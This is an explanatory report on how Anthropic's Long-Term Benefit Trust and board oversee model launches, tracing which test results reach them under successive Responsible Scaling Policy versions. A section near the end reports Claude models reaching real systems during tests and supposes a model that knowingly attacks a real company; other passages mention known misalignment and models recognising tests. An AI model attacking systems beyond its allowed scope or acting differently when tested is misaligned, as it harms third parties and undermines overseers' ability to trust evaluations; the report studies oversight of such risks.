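*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-offering documents give the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Both can be right, because the Trust has approval rights over a few matters but not over most launches.

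The trustees' right to approve Risk Reports comes closest to a veto. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help an amateur with part of making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards would stop only some attempts to use it this way. Managers might argue that releasing the model would add little danger because a rival's model already gives almost the same help. The trustees could refuse to approve a report that relied on this argument from marginal risk. Managers would not need the trustees' approval if they argued instead that the safeguards were good enough.

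How often the right to approve applies depends on how much a decision must rest on marginal risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve the report if the decision is partly based on marginal risk, but Sharma, writing some months later, said the decision must rely "heavily" on it. One paragraph about competitors might be enough to bring in the trustees under the first test, while under Sharma's version managers could more easily avoid this by resting their case on something else. Sharma also asked who makes sure that Anthropic gets the approvals before it proceeds.

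### From a trustee's worry to a stopped launch

For an ordinary launch, the trustees have to act through other people. Suppose a trustee reads, ten days before a launch, that testers got past a model's safeguards in three attempts out of ten, and thinks the company should fix this before launching. The times below are rough guesses that assume everyone treats the matter as urgent.

| Step | What could hold it up | Possible time |
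|---|---|---|
| The trustee persuades the other trustees | They want to read the test results themselves | 1–3 days |
| The trustees advise Amodei and the directors to delay | Managers think the safeguards are good enough | 1–2 days |
| The board meets and votes on a delay | Directors disagree or ask for more data | 1–4 days |
| The board dismisses Amodei if he defies the vote | It needs a successor, and the staff may revolt | Days to weeks |
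| The Trust replaces directors who refuse to delay | It needs suitable candidates | Days to months |

The first three steps together take three to nine days, so the trustees might have just enough time to stop the launch if the directors agree with them. Amodei could also make the later steps unnecessary by accepting the advice on the second or third day. But if the trustees had to replace directors, they would probably be too late to prevent the launch and could only get the model withdrawn.

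The number of directors the trustees must persuade depends on whether the Trust's fourth board seat is filled. If it is, and all four of the Trust's directors vote for a delay, they would win 4–3 even if everyone else opposed it. If the seat is empty, the vote would be 3–3. Dario Amodei could then let the launch go ahead if the new charter kept the old rule on ties, and the trustees would have to win over Daniela Amodei or Razavi, or quickly elect a fourth director.

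The directors the Trust elects also do not have to follow its instructions. Anthropic's stated public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but its directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. A director could lawfully decide that a small gain in safety does not justify the cost of a month's delay. Anthropic does not appear to have a rule like OpenAI's, which requires directors to consider only the mission when making safety decisions.

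If two of the Trust's four directors sided with management, the vote would be 5–2 against a delay, and the Trust would have to replace both. The Trust can remove a director quickly, but it may need longer to find a good replacement. Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four months, though the trustees may have had no reason to hurry then, and in an emergency they could elect someone they had already vetted. But a new director would still need time to understand the test results before voting to overrule the company's managers.

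Dismissing Amodei would be riskier still, since his staff might revolt as OpenAI's did when its board fired Altman. Anthropic's board would be more likely to succeed if it could point to a specific test result that also worried the staff.

### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic filed for its share offering on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. In between, it amended the filing to add financial results and new text about AI safety (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker still reported the same basic division of power, in which the Trust chooses four of seven directors and the founders control general shareholder votes.

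The founders' control comes from a single Class F share, which belongs to a company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including both Amodeis. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Issuing more shares can't dilute that 50.1%. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

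If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares, which the public can buy. The founders lose the special share once the number of them still at the company, out of seven, has been below three for 90 days. The Trust's Class T share has no end date.

These terms protect safety decisions from public shareholders, who could not vote out the directors responsible if the board delayed a model and the share price fell. The founders could replace the three directors they control, but not the Trust's. The terms give much less protection if the founders want to launch the model, because they control those three seats and one of them is chief executive.

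The Trust's majority is also less secure than it looks, because filling one of its four seats requires an additional approval, as Sharma pointed out. If whoever held that approval rejected every candidate, the trustees could freely choose only three of the seven directors. KSL reported that Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. A senior manager therefore helps look for people who will oversee management, though this need not weaken the Trust, which elects its own directors.

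Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the Trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggering makes a board harder to take over, but it could also slow the trustees down unless they can remove their directors mid-term.

### Can anyone override the Trust?

The Trust's designers wanted a way to correct it if the experiment went wrong. In a 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree a change with the board or with the shareholders, or a large enough majority of shareholders could impose one without the trustees' consent. The designers called the last of these a "failsafe", and the majority it required was to grow over time.

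Critics objected that a failsafe for shareholders could defeat the Trust's purpose, since the trustees were supposed to be able to act against shareholders' financial interests. They also couldn't tell how easy the failsafe was to use, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critical reading of the charter, concluded that most of the shareholders' power over the Trust probably came from the unpublished agreement, particularly their right to "enforce" it. How easily shareholders could use the failsafe also depended on who owned each kind of share, since a few large investors could reach a high threshold more easily than thousands of small ones.

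In the September 2026 version of the charter, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several other share classes. This offered only some reassurance, because any override would have to be somewhere else, presumably in the trust agreement.

Jesse Fried, a law scholar, compared OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper that Fortune (2026) covered in June. He thought Anthropic's arrangement was the better model but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. He argued that people should judge such arrangements over decades, because a company's present leaders may have "successors who are not as congenial".

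Anthropic answered the complaint about secrecy in October by publishing the trust agreement and a founders' agreement with its filing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The company wrote that the structure can change because it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It added that even if someone not bound by the company's mission obtained the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose. Anthropic declined to comment for the Reuters report that KSL carried.

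Investors' right to enforce the Trust looks less threatening in the published agreement. Enforcing a trust means going to court to make the trustees obey its terms, which is different from overruling a decision they were entitled to make. Somebody needs this right, because a trust set up for a purpose may have no individual beneficiary who could sue. Sharma reported that outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before they can use it. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October, that stake would cost $75 billion even if those shares made up only half the company. But Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement separately, so the people the trustees are supposed to check could sue them.

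The power to override the Trust now seems to lie mainly with the founders and the staff. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trustees if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters, and they lose these shares if they join a competitor. This should ease fears that Amazon or Google would dissolve the Trust to protect an investment, since both mostly hold shares without votes. It is less reassuring for anyone who expects the trustees to restrain Amodei, who is a founder.

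In a dispute over a dangerous model, the employees might therefore have the deciding vote. They might side with Amodei, especially if a delay threatened the value of their shares. They might side with the trustees if the test results alarmed them, but they would have to know the results.

An override would probably matter more for the Trust's survival than for any one launch. The board can order a delay in a single meeting, and the engineers might fix the fault before the founders could organise a vote of the employees. But trustees who delayed several profitable models could lose their powers before the next one was ready.

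## Which test results reach Anthropic's board and trust, and when?

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic promised to send its directors and trustees the safety reports on a major new model before launching it. Since then it has promised them a broader Risk Report every three to six months, sent after the chief executive approves it. Anthropic can therefore launch a model before either body gets a report that covers it. The trustees have also gained some rights, including the right to call for an outside review. All of these promises are in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic can change with the board's approval.

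### Results sent "promptly"

The first RSP, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to testing for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods) had grown fourfold. It also committed to pausing training if a test produced a warning before the next level's protections were ready.

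Anthropic promised to "share results of ASL evaluations promptly with Anthropic's governing bodies", including the board and the Trust. The promise entitled both bodies to the results but gave them no power to stop anything, and Anthropic did not define "promptly". But the duty to share results began when a test was run, and some tests were run in the middle of training, so the directors should have heard about a dangerous model well before its launch came up for discussion.

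The board also had some control over the tests, because the policy described them and the board had to approve any change to the policy. Anthropic loosened this arrangement in October 2024, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

Each quarter, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to report to the board and the trust on how well the company was carrying out the policy, including any deficiencies. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted some deficiencies. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

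The missing techniques matter more than the three days, because a test without them can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic wrote that its internal Capability Report disclosed this weakness, so a director could have learned of it from the full report but might have missed it by reading only the scores.

### Reports "before moving forward"

In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic made the Capability Report a formal step and added the Safeguards Report. The policy required a Capability Report on any model notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully tested, but did not name the team responsible for it. The report had to identify the most likely ways the model could cause mass harm and give strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. Testers also had to try hard enough to draw those skills out, including on versions of the model without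 safety training.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the capability thresholds, and whether to launch it. A model that was not far enough below them needed the stricter ASL-3 protections. Staff described these in a Safeguards Report, and the same two executives decided whether the protections were good enough.

If the executives chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to both the board and the Trust "before moving forward". This was also only a right to notice, because the clause gave neither body the power to block the decision. It was still a better promise than OpenAI's, which is only that company leaders will brief the safety committee. Anthropic's directors and trustees were supposed to get the report itself and any feedback on it while they could still object. However, the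 clause set no minimum reading time, so an email an hour before launch would have met the requirement.

The clause also left several gaps:

- A model that was not "notably more capable" needed no further testing, so there would be no new report to send.
- The executives had to share a report only if they decided to proceed. If they held a model back, the directors might not learn what had worried them.
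- Hacking ability had no threshold. By version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to test for it before or after deployment and to record notable results alongside the Capability Reports.
- If the company needed temporary protections, the executives had to share their plan with both bodies, but not necessarily before using it.

Version 2.0 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. In the passage on safeguards, Anthropic promised to share "the underlying Capability Report", not the Safeguards Report. Version 2.2 has the correct name. A strict reader could argue that for a time the directors had no right to see the Safeguards Report, though Anthropic probably never meant this.

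### The launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 protections, on 22 May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. The RSP therefore required the company to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

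The board had to approve changes to the relevant rules after consulting the Trust, so both should have dealt with the rules twice that spring. On 31 March, Anthropic published version 2.1, which added a higher weapons threshold for models that could help state programmes. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process a model's weights. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

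So by 14 May the directors should have known that Anthropic was changing a standard it was about to use. But approving a standard doesn't show whether a particular model and its protections meet it, so the directors still needed the reports.

Before the launch, Anthropic staff had to write a Safeguards Report on the new protections and assess the model's capabilities further to show that it did not need ASL-4, the next level up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to accept both conclusions, then send their decision and the supporting documents to the directors and trustees by 22 May.

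It is unclear how much earlier the reports on Opus 4 arrived, because Anthropic's public log of the policy records the change of 14 May but not when anyone received them. Sending the reports that same day would have satisfied the new rules and given the trustees eight days, probably enough to persuade the board to delay the launch. Sending them on the evening of 21 May would also have satisfied the rules, but would have left the trustees almost no chance of persuading the board.

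### Risk Reports and the calendar

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, GovAI explained, the company had committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The change also made directors' jobs harder, because they now have to judge an argument that a model's benefits justify its risks instead of comparing a report with a list of required protections.

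Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's own experts draft the Risk Report, which replaced the Capability and Safeguards Reports, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the report's assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans. After approving the report, they "will promptly share their decision(s), the underlying Risk Report, and internal feedback" with the board and the Trust.

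This notice comes after the decision, and the words "before moving forward" no longer appear. Anthropic still usually seeks feedback from outside experts, but the two executives no longer have to share it with the directors.

The larger change is that Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. Suppose it published one on 10 May, finished testing a new model on 1 June, and launched the model on 1 July. Under the 2023 policy, the directors and trustees should have had the test results in early June. Under the 2024 policy, they would have had the reports by the day of the launch. Under version 3, the next Risk Report would be due between 10 August and 10 November, 40 to 132 days after the launch.

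The wait could be even longer, at about seven months. Since July 2026, each report has only had to cover models in use on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, so a model launched the day after that date could be left out until the next report six months later.

When Anthropic launches a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks. Directors and trustees can read this when the public does, but the RSP does not require anyone to send it to them first. Managers may well brief the directors earlier, and the directors can ask them to.

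In some ways, Risk Reports give the directors more information than the old documents did. Each one covers all of Anthropic's public models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The internal models must include any that do large-scale research with no human involvement. Anthropic also has to explain any decision since the last report to start using such a model internally, and say whether that decision still looks reasonable. The directors therefore learn about risky internal use even if Anthropic never sells the model, though possibly months later.

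Results of hacking tests are still not guaranteed to reach the board or the trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems with harmful aims in sensitive settings, and automated research. A Risk Report must cover these dangers, and Anthropic can add others. If a new model broke into fourteen of twenty simulated networks, as in the invented case, the policy would not require anyone to tell the directors.

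### When notice becomes approval

The exception is a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, an argument about competitors' models. The board and the Trust must both approve such a report, but only if the argument "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". Managers could therefore use it in a minor way without asking the board or the Trust. GovAI used the word "partly", which comes from a neighbouring, looser rule about what such a report must contain.

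Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application," which would include whether the role is major. The officer is also one of the two people who approve the report. The trustees might disagree with the officer, but they would see the report only after the officer had decided that it did not need their approval.

Even so, the Trust has more power here than before, because the trustees can now refuse to let Anthropic lower its required safeguards. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower them if a reckless competitor had already made the world more dangerous. It appears to have meant doing this by changing the policy, which needed the board's approval but only consultation with the Trust.

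### An outside review at the Trust's request

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, gave the trustees no power to call for an outside review. The company only had to consult them and the board when choosing reviewers. Version 3.2 changed this on 29 April. The Trust can now ask Anthropic for an outside review, public or private, of all or any part of a Risk Report. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but still only has to consult the board.

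Reviewers need experience of how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and they must have good reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the individuals doing the work and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also can't be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers get a version of the report with almost nothing removed. They assess its reasoning, state any disagreements, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

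Outside review could help trustees who have no technical training, but it is slow. After sending a report to the board and the Trust, Anthropic has up to a week to send it to the reviewers, and it asks them to comment within 30 days. The trustees might not have the comments until 37 days after they receive the report. The policy doesn't stop the company from selling or using the models in the meantime. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust begin theirs, and may later require this.

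The Trust can also help make a review compulsory. Anthropic must get one if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Either the board or the Trust can decide alone that a report is significantly redacted, but the company decides whether the model is highly capable.

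Version 3.2 also requires regular briefings for the Trust on matters including model training, capability tests and safeguards. This is the only requirement in the current policy that might bring test results to the trustees before a launch. Anthropic doesn't define "regularly", and a briefing need not include a full report, but trustees who hear about a worrying result can ask for more. The policy doesn't require similar briefings for the board, perhaps because directors can already demand information from managers.

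The trustees have at least one regular opportunity to comment in public. The annual *Public Benefit Report*, in which Anthropic (2026) assesses its progress towards its charter, ends with a commentary from the Trust.

Two more versions have followed. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, among other changes, required Anthropic to give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Most staff now get a version with small redactions. The smaller readership matters to the trustees because employees who have read the full report are well placed to warn them about anything it understates. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

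### Reports of broken rules

The board also hears about breaches of the policy, such as staff skipping a required test. An alarming test result that managers handle correctly is not a breach, so it wouldn't reach the board this way.

In 2023 the quarterly report on deficiencies went to both the board and the Trust, but by version 2.2 the policy mentioned only the board. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to notify the directors promptly of breaches that posed a material risk, and could put minor ones in a quarterly summary. Because the officer also ran the policy, Anthropic promised to create another way for complaints about the officer to reach a director.

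Version 3 lets employees choose whom to report to, including at least one executive who does not work for the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the recipients must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, "whether substantiated or not", and the company must tell it promptly if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic also published new internal rules that let employees ask informally whether something might break the policy.

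The trustees have no right to these updates, so they would have to learn about a breach from a briefing or from the directors they elected. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The firm could presumably check whether the directors and trustees got the Opus 4 reports on time, but the policy does not specify who receives the firm's findings.

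| Version | What Anthropic must send | To whom | When | Right to respond | Breaches of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Results of safety-level tests | Board and Trust | "Promptly"; no link to launch | Notice only | Board and Trust: quarterly, sooner if substantial |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Decision, Capability or Safeguards Report, and feedback | Board and Trust | After the decision, before launch | Notice only | Board: promptly if the risk is material |
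| 3.0 and 3.1 (February to April 2026) | Decision, Risk Report and internal feedback | Board and Trust | Promptly after the decision; may be after launch | Notice; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board: quarterly, and promptly if serious |
| 3.2 to 3.4 (since April 2026) | The same, plus regular briefings | Board and Trust; briefings for the Trust only | The same | The same, plus the Trust can request outside review and must approve reviewers | The same |

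### The August report and the November threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives an idea of what the directors and trustees now have to read. It is more than 80 pages long and covers the company's Mythos 5 model and another that it calls only "Model 2". Much of it is a chain of numbered claims, for example that the expected harm from known misalignment (ways the models are already known to act against their developers' intentions) is low. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong, for instance that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

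METR reviewed the part of the report on automated research, using a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It is unclear whether the Trust requested this review or approved METR as the reviewer.

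METR published its review on 5 November, at least 66 days after the Risk Report came out. METR may not have been working under the RSP's procedure, in which Anthropic only asks for comments within 30 days. Still, trustees who want a thorough independent opinion may have to wait much longer than 37 days.

The disagreement also affects when an outside review is compulsory. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated research, roughly the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In a borderline case, the company can avoid a compulsory review by deciding that its model falls short. The Trust can request a review regardless of that decision.

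Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen in its current models. In the 9 November system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since the system card's concerns a single model and the one to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

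The directors had good reason to ask about the finding by 10 November, because US law can make them personally liable for errors in such a filing. Being a trustee carries no similar responsibility, so the trustees depended more on their briefings.

The next Risk Report is due by the end of February 2027. Anthropic could argue that an outside review is still optional, because it has met the threshold as a company without concluding that any particular model has crossed it. The Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether that reading is correct. The trustees could request a review themselves without settling that question, but Anthropic could keep using the models during the review.

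## Have Anthropic's board or trust ever acted on a test result?

There seems to be no public record of Anthropic's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust delaying, changing or openly questioning a launch because of a test result. Anthropic has held a model back and added costly safeguards after worrying test results, but it has credited those decisions to the company as a whole. The directors and trustees may still have acted privately. OpenAI's safety committee also had no known record of delaying models until its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about one such delay.

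### What the trustees have said

Anthropic presents the Trust as doing more than electing directors. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic called the Trust "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission". When it asked the public for its hardest questions about AI, Anthropic wrote that the Trust had "provided impartial oversight" of the company's progress on its mission since early in its history. An example of a launch that the trustees had changed would support these claims better than either description does.

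The trustees' most direct opportunity to describe acting on a test result is the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The commentary is at most two pages long, and the report covers five broad goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits. Even frank trustees could hardly explain the tests, dates and disagreements behind a particular launch in that space. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company had made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and readers shouldn't be expected to take the Trust's oversight on faith either.

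When Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became a trustee in October, he said that as a grandfather he wanted to help ensure that AI benefits humanity in the long term (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). As a new trustee, he could not have described earlier reviews. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, would be a better person to ask about them.

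Sharma reports that, according to Anthropic's share-offering documents, the company's Frontier Red Team studies abilities that could help cyberattackers before each release. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. In Sharma's words, the board's safety and risk committee "helps oversee" safety and security, which leaves unclear whether it questions every launch or only hears periodic summaries.

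### Who held back Mythos?

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest known case to a test result stopping a launch. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the model off general sale, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

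Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay among the choices the company had made for safety that cost it money. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed the company's failings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the choices on Amodei's list were costly. But he thought other legitimate considerations had forced the choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not easily see. If the Mythos delay was one of those cases, the hacking tests were only part of the reason for it.

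Amodei credited the whole list to Anthropic. He is also a director, so at least one board member knew about the Mythos decision, but outsiders can't tell whether the others voted on it, gave advice or heard about it afterwards. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) did not require managers to tell the board about hacking tests, and the rule requiring regular briefings for the Trust took effect only on 29 April. Managers probably told the board informally, since directors would expect to hear that the company was holding back such an important product.

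Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's biological safeguards are very strong "because we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". These trials measure how much better people do at a task relevant to making a biological weapon when a model helps them. His statement is unusually direct evidence that test results led to a costly decision. But when Anthropic first applied the stricter protections, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy did not require the consent of the board or the Trust.

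### The board's votes on the rules

The RSP's revisions are better evidence that the board has acted on safety matters. Anthropic issued five new versions between February and July 2026, so if it followed its procedure, the board approved changes five times in about five months. But those decisions were about the rules for testing, and a director could have supported all five without reading any model's test results.

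Version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional commitment to pause, came out on 24 February, seven weeks before Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees were a majority of the board. The trustees therefore probably could not have blocked Version 3.0 through the directors they had chosen. Version 3.2, which gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews, took effect on 29 April, two weeks after the announcement. The new majority may have used its votes to strengthen the Trust, but Anthropic's staff had probably started drafting the change earlier, and managers may have wanted it too.

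Calvin included version 3.0 in his list of failings, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. The trustees' opinion would have been useful, because they own no shares and Anthropic had to consult them. If they supported the change, their reasons might persuade some critics. The board went ahead with it, so an objection from the trustees would show that consulting them has little effect.

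The trustees are not publicly known to have used their new right to request an outside review. METR's review of the August Risk Report is the obvious candidate, but it is unclear who requested it. The trustees can also request a private review, so they may have used the right without outsiders knowing.

### Claude's break-ins

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also reached real systems during tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration had caused the incidents and that they were not a sign of bad goals in the models. After Calvin criticised the letter, Anthropic walked it back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

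Suppose engineers leave a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and a model that is supposed to attack a practice server attacks a real company instead. Directors would need to know whether the model realised the server was real. If it had no way to tell, the engineers can fix the problem by disconnecting the environment. But if it knew and carried on, it might do the same on a customer's network, which would be a reason to question the next launch even after the test was repaired.

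It is not publicly known when the directors or trustees learned of the incidents, or whether they saw the letter before Anthropic sent it. Managers could have mentioned the incidents at the Trust's regular briefings, though the briefings did not set a deadline for doing so. Both bodies were due to receive the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. A trustee who had read about the break-ins could have asked whether they weakened that argument.

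A director might have pressed managers to withdraw the letter's explanation, but they could also have withdrawn it because of public criticism. OpenAI at least wrote in its first announcement about Hugging Face that it was briefing its safety committee.

| Date | Event | Finding or reason | Who decided, as far as is public | Known role of the board or Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the RSP | The board had to approve the related rule changes; both bodies were due the reports |
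| April 2026 | Restricted release of Mythos Preview | Leap in hacking ability | Anthropic | None |
| June 2026 | Withdrawal of two models | Export control order | The Trump administration | None |
| July 2026 | Disclosure of the break-ins, then the letter to Congress | Claude models reached real systems during tests | Anthropic | None |
| November 2026 | METR's review of part of the August Risk Report | Dispute over the threshold for automated research | Unclear who requested the review | Unclear |

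### Passive overseer or backstop?

Critics infer from this record that the Trust is passive. Since 2023 Anthropic has launched many models, loosened parts of its safety policy and disclosed the break-ins, and the trustees have not publicly objected to any of these actions. They also left one of their board seats empty for more than four months in 2026. Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Other critics doubt that Anthropic's directors would dismiss an executive over a safety failure.

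One trustee's move to a job at Anthropic has added to the doubts about the Trust's independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reported. He was therefore a trustee when Anthropic restricted Mythos, rewrote the RSP and disclosed the break-ins, and he should know what the Trust did each time. A trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though there is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's judgment.

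Defenders reply that the Trust's job is to choose good directors and to step in if the company abandons its mission, while managers handle launches. The Trust has taken over most of the shareholders' role in electing directors, and shareholders in an ordinary company rarely have a say in a particular product. This view fits Anthropic's filing, which describes the Trust's purpose as helping to ensure that the company's management "responsibly balances its goals". If managers have done that, the trustees had no reason to intervene.

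Trustees could also intervene too readily. The law scholar Jesse Fried and his co-authors warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", according to Fortune. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and his co-authors argue that such guardians could harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors. If they blocked a model on weak evidence, Anthropic might lose customers to a less careful developer, and the trustees might lose the staff's support in the next dispute.

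The defence that the trustees are a backstop was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic has since given them regular briefings, a right to outside reviews and a veto over certain Risk Reports, which are tools for people who are expected to follow the tests. Even trustees who wait for a serious failure must understand the test results about as well as those who question every launch, or they may not recognise the failure in time.

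The board also can't easily defend inaction by saying that its role is to wait for an emergency, because its ordinary job is to supervise managers. That defence would not excuse the two members who sit on a committee for safety and risk if they never questioned a launch.

The directors also couldn't easily argue that Anthropic can't afford a delay. Sharma, an expert on AI standards, suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief how much a 90-day delay would cost. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and its cash at $131 billion. Even if a delay had wiped out all of that quarter's growth, the lost revenue would have been about $5.2 billion, or 4% of the company's cash. The board might worry more about permanently losing customers to a rival.

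### How much the silence counts

The lack of a known intervention is evidence of a passive Trust only if outsiders would probably have heard about an active one. Suppose an active Trust would have changed three launches since 2023, and outsiders had a 10% chance of learning about each. They would have had a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of hearing about none. Someone who initially thought an active and a passive Trust were equally likely should now put the chance of a passive one at 58%. If outsiders had a 50% chance of learning about each intervention, that figure would be 89%.

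These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's history suggests that the chance of the public hearing about such an action is low. Its committee's two formal requests became public only when Kolter testified in a lawsuit about something else. No Anthropic director or trustee has given comparable public testimony. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so a lawsuit might produce some.

The Trust's influence would also be harder to see than the OpenAI committee's. The committee can halt a release, so it has reason to record a formal request, while trustees mostly give advice. If Shah persuaded Amodei over the phone to delay a model by two weeks, Anthropic might not announce the delay, and if it did, it would present the delay as its own decision.

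OpenAI has also made it clearer who has access to what information. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, like Kolter, is a non-voting observer on the company's board, which is more access than the agreement with California guarantees him. But there is still little evidence on OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much. The board's most drastic act, dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, is not known to have been a response to a test result. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

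Both companies could leave better evidence for future investigators. Sharma proposes that when someone overrides a pause, the company should record that person's name and reasons before the release. If Anthropic kept such records for its launches and included the advice of directors and trustees, a court or an outside reviewer could check whether the advice had affected the decision.

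## Can the members judge what they are given?

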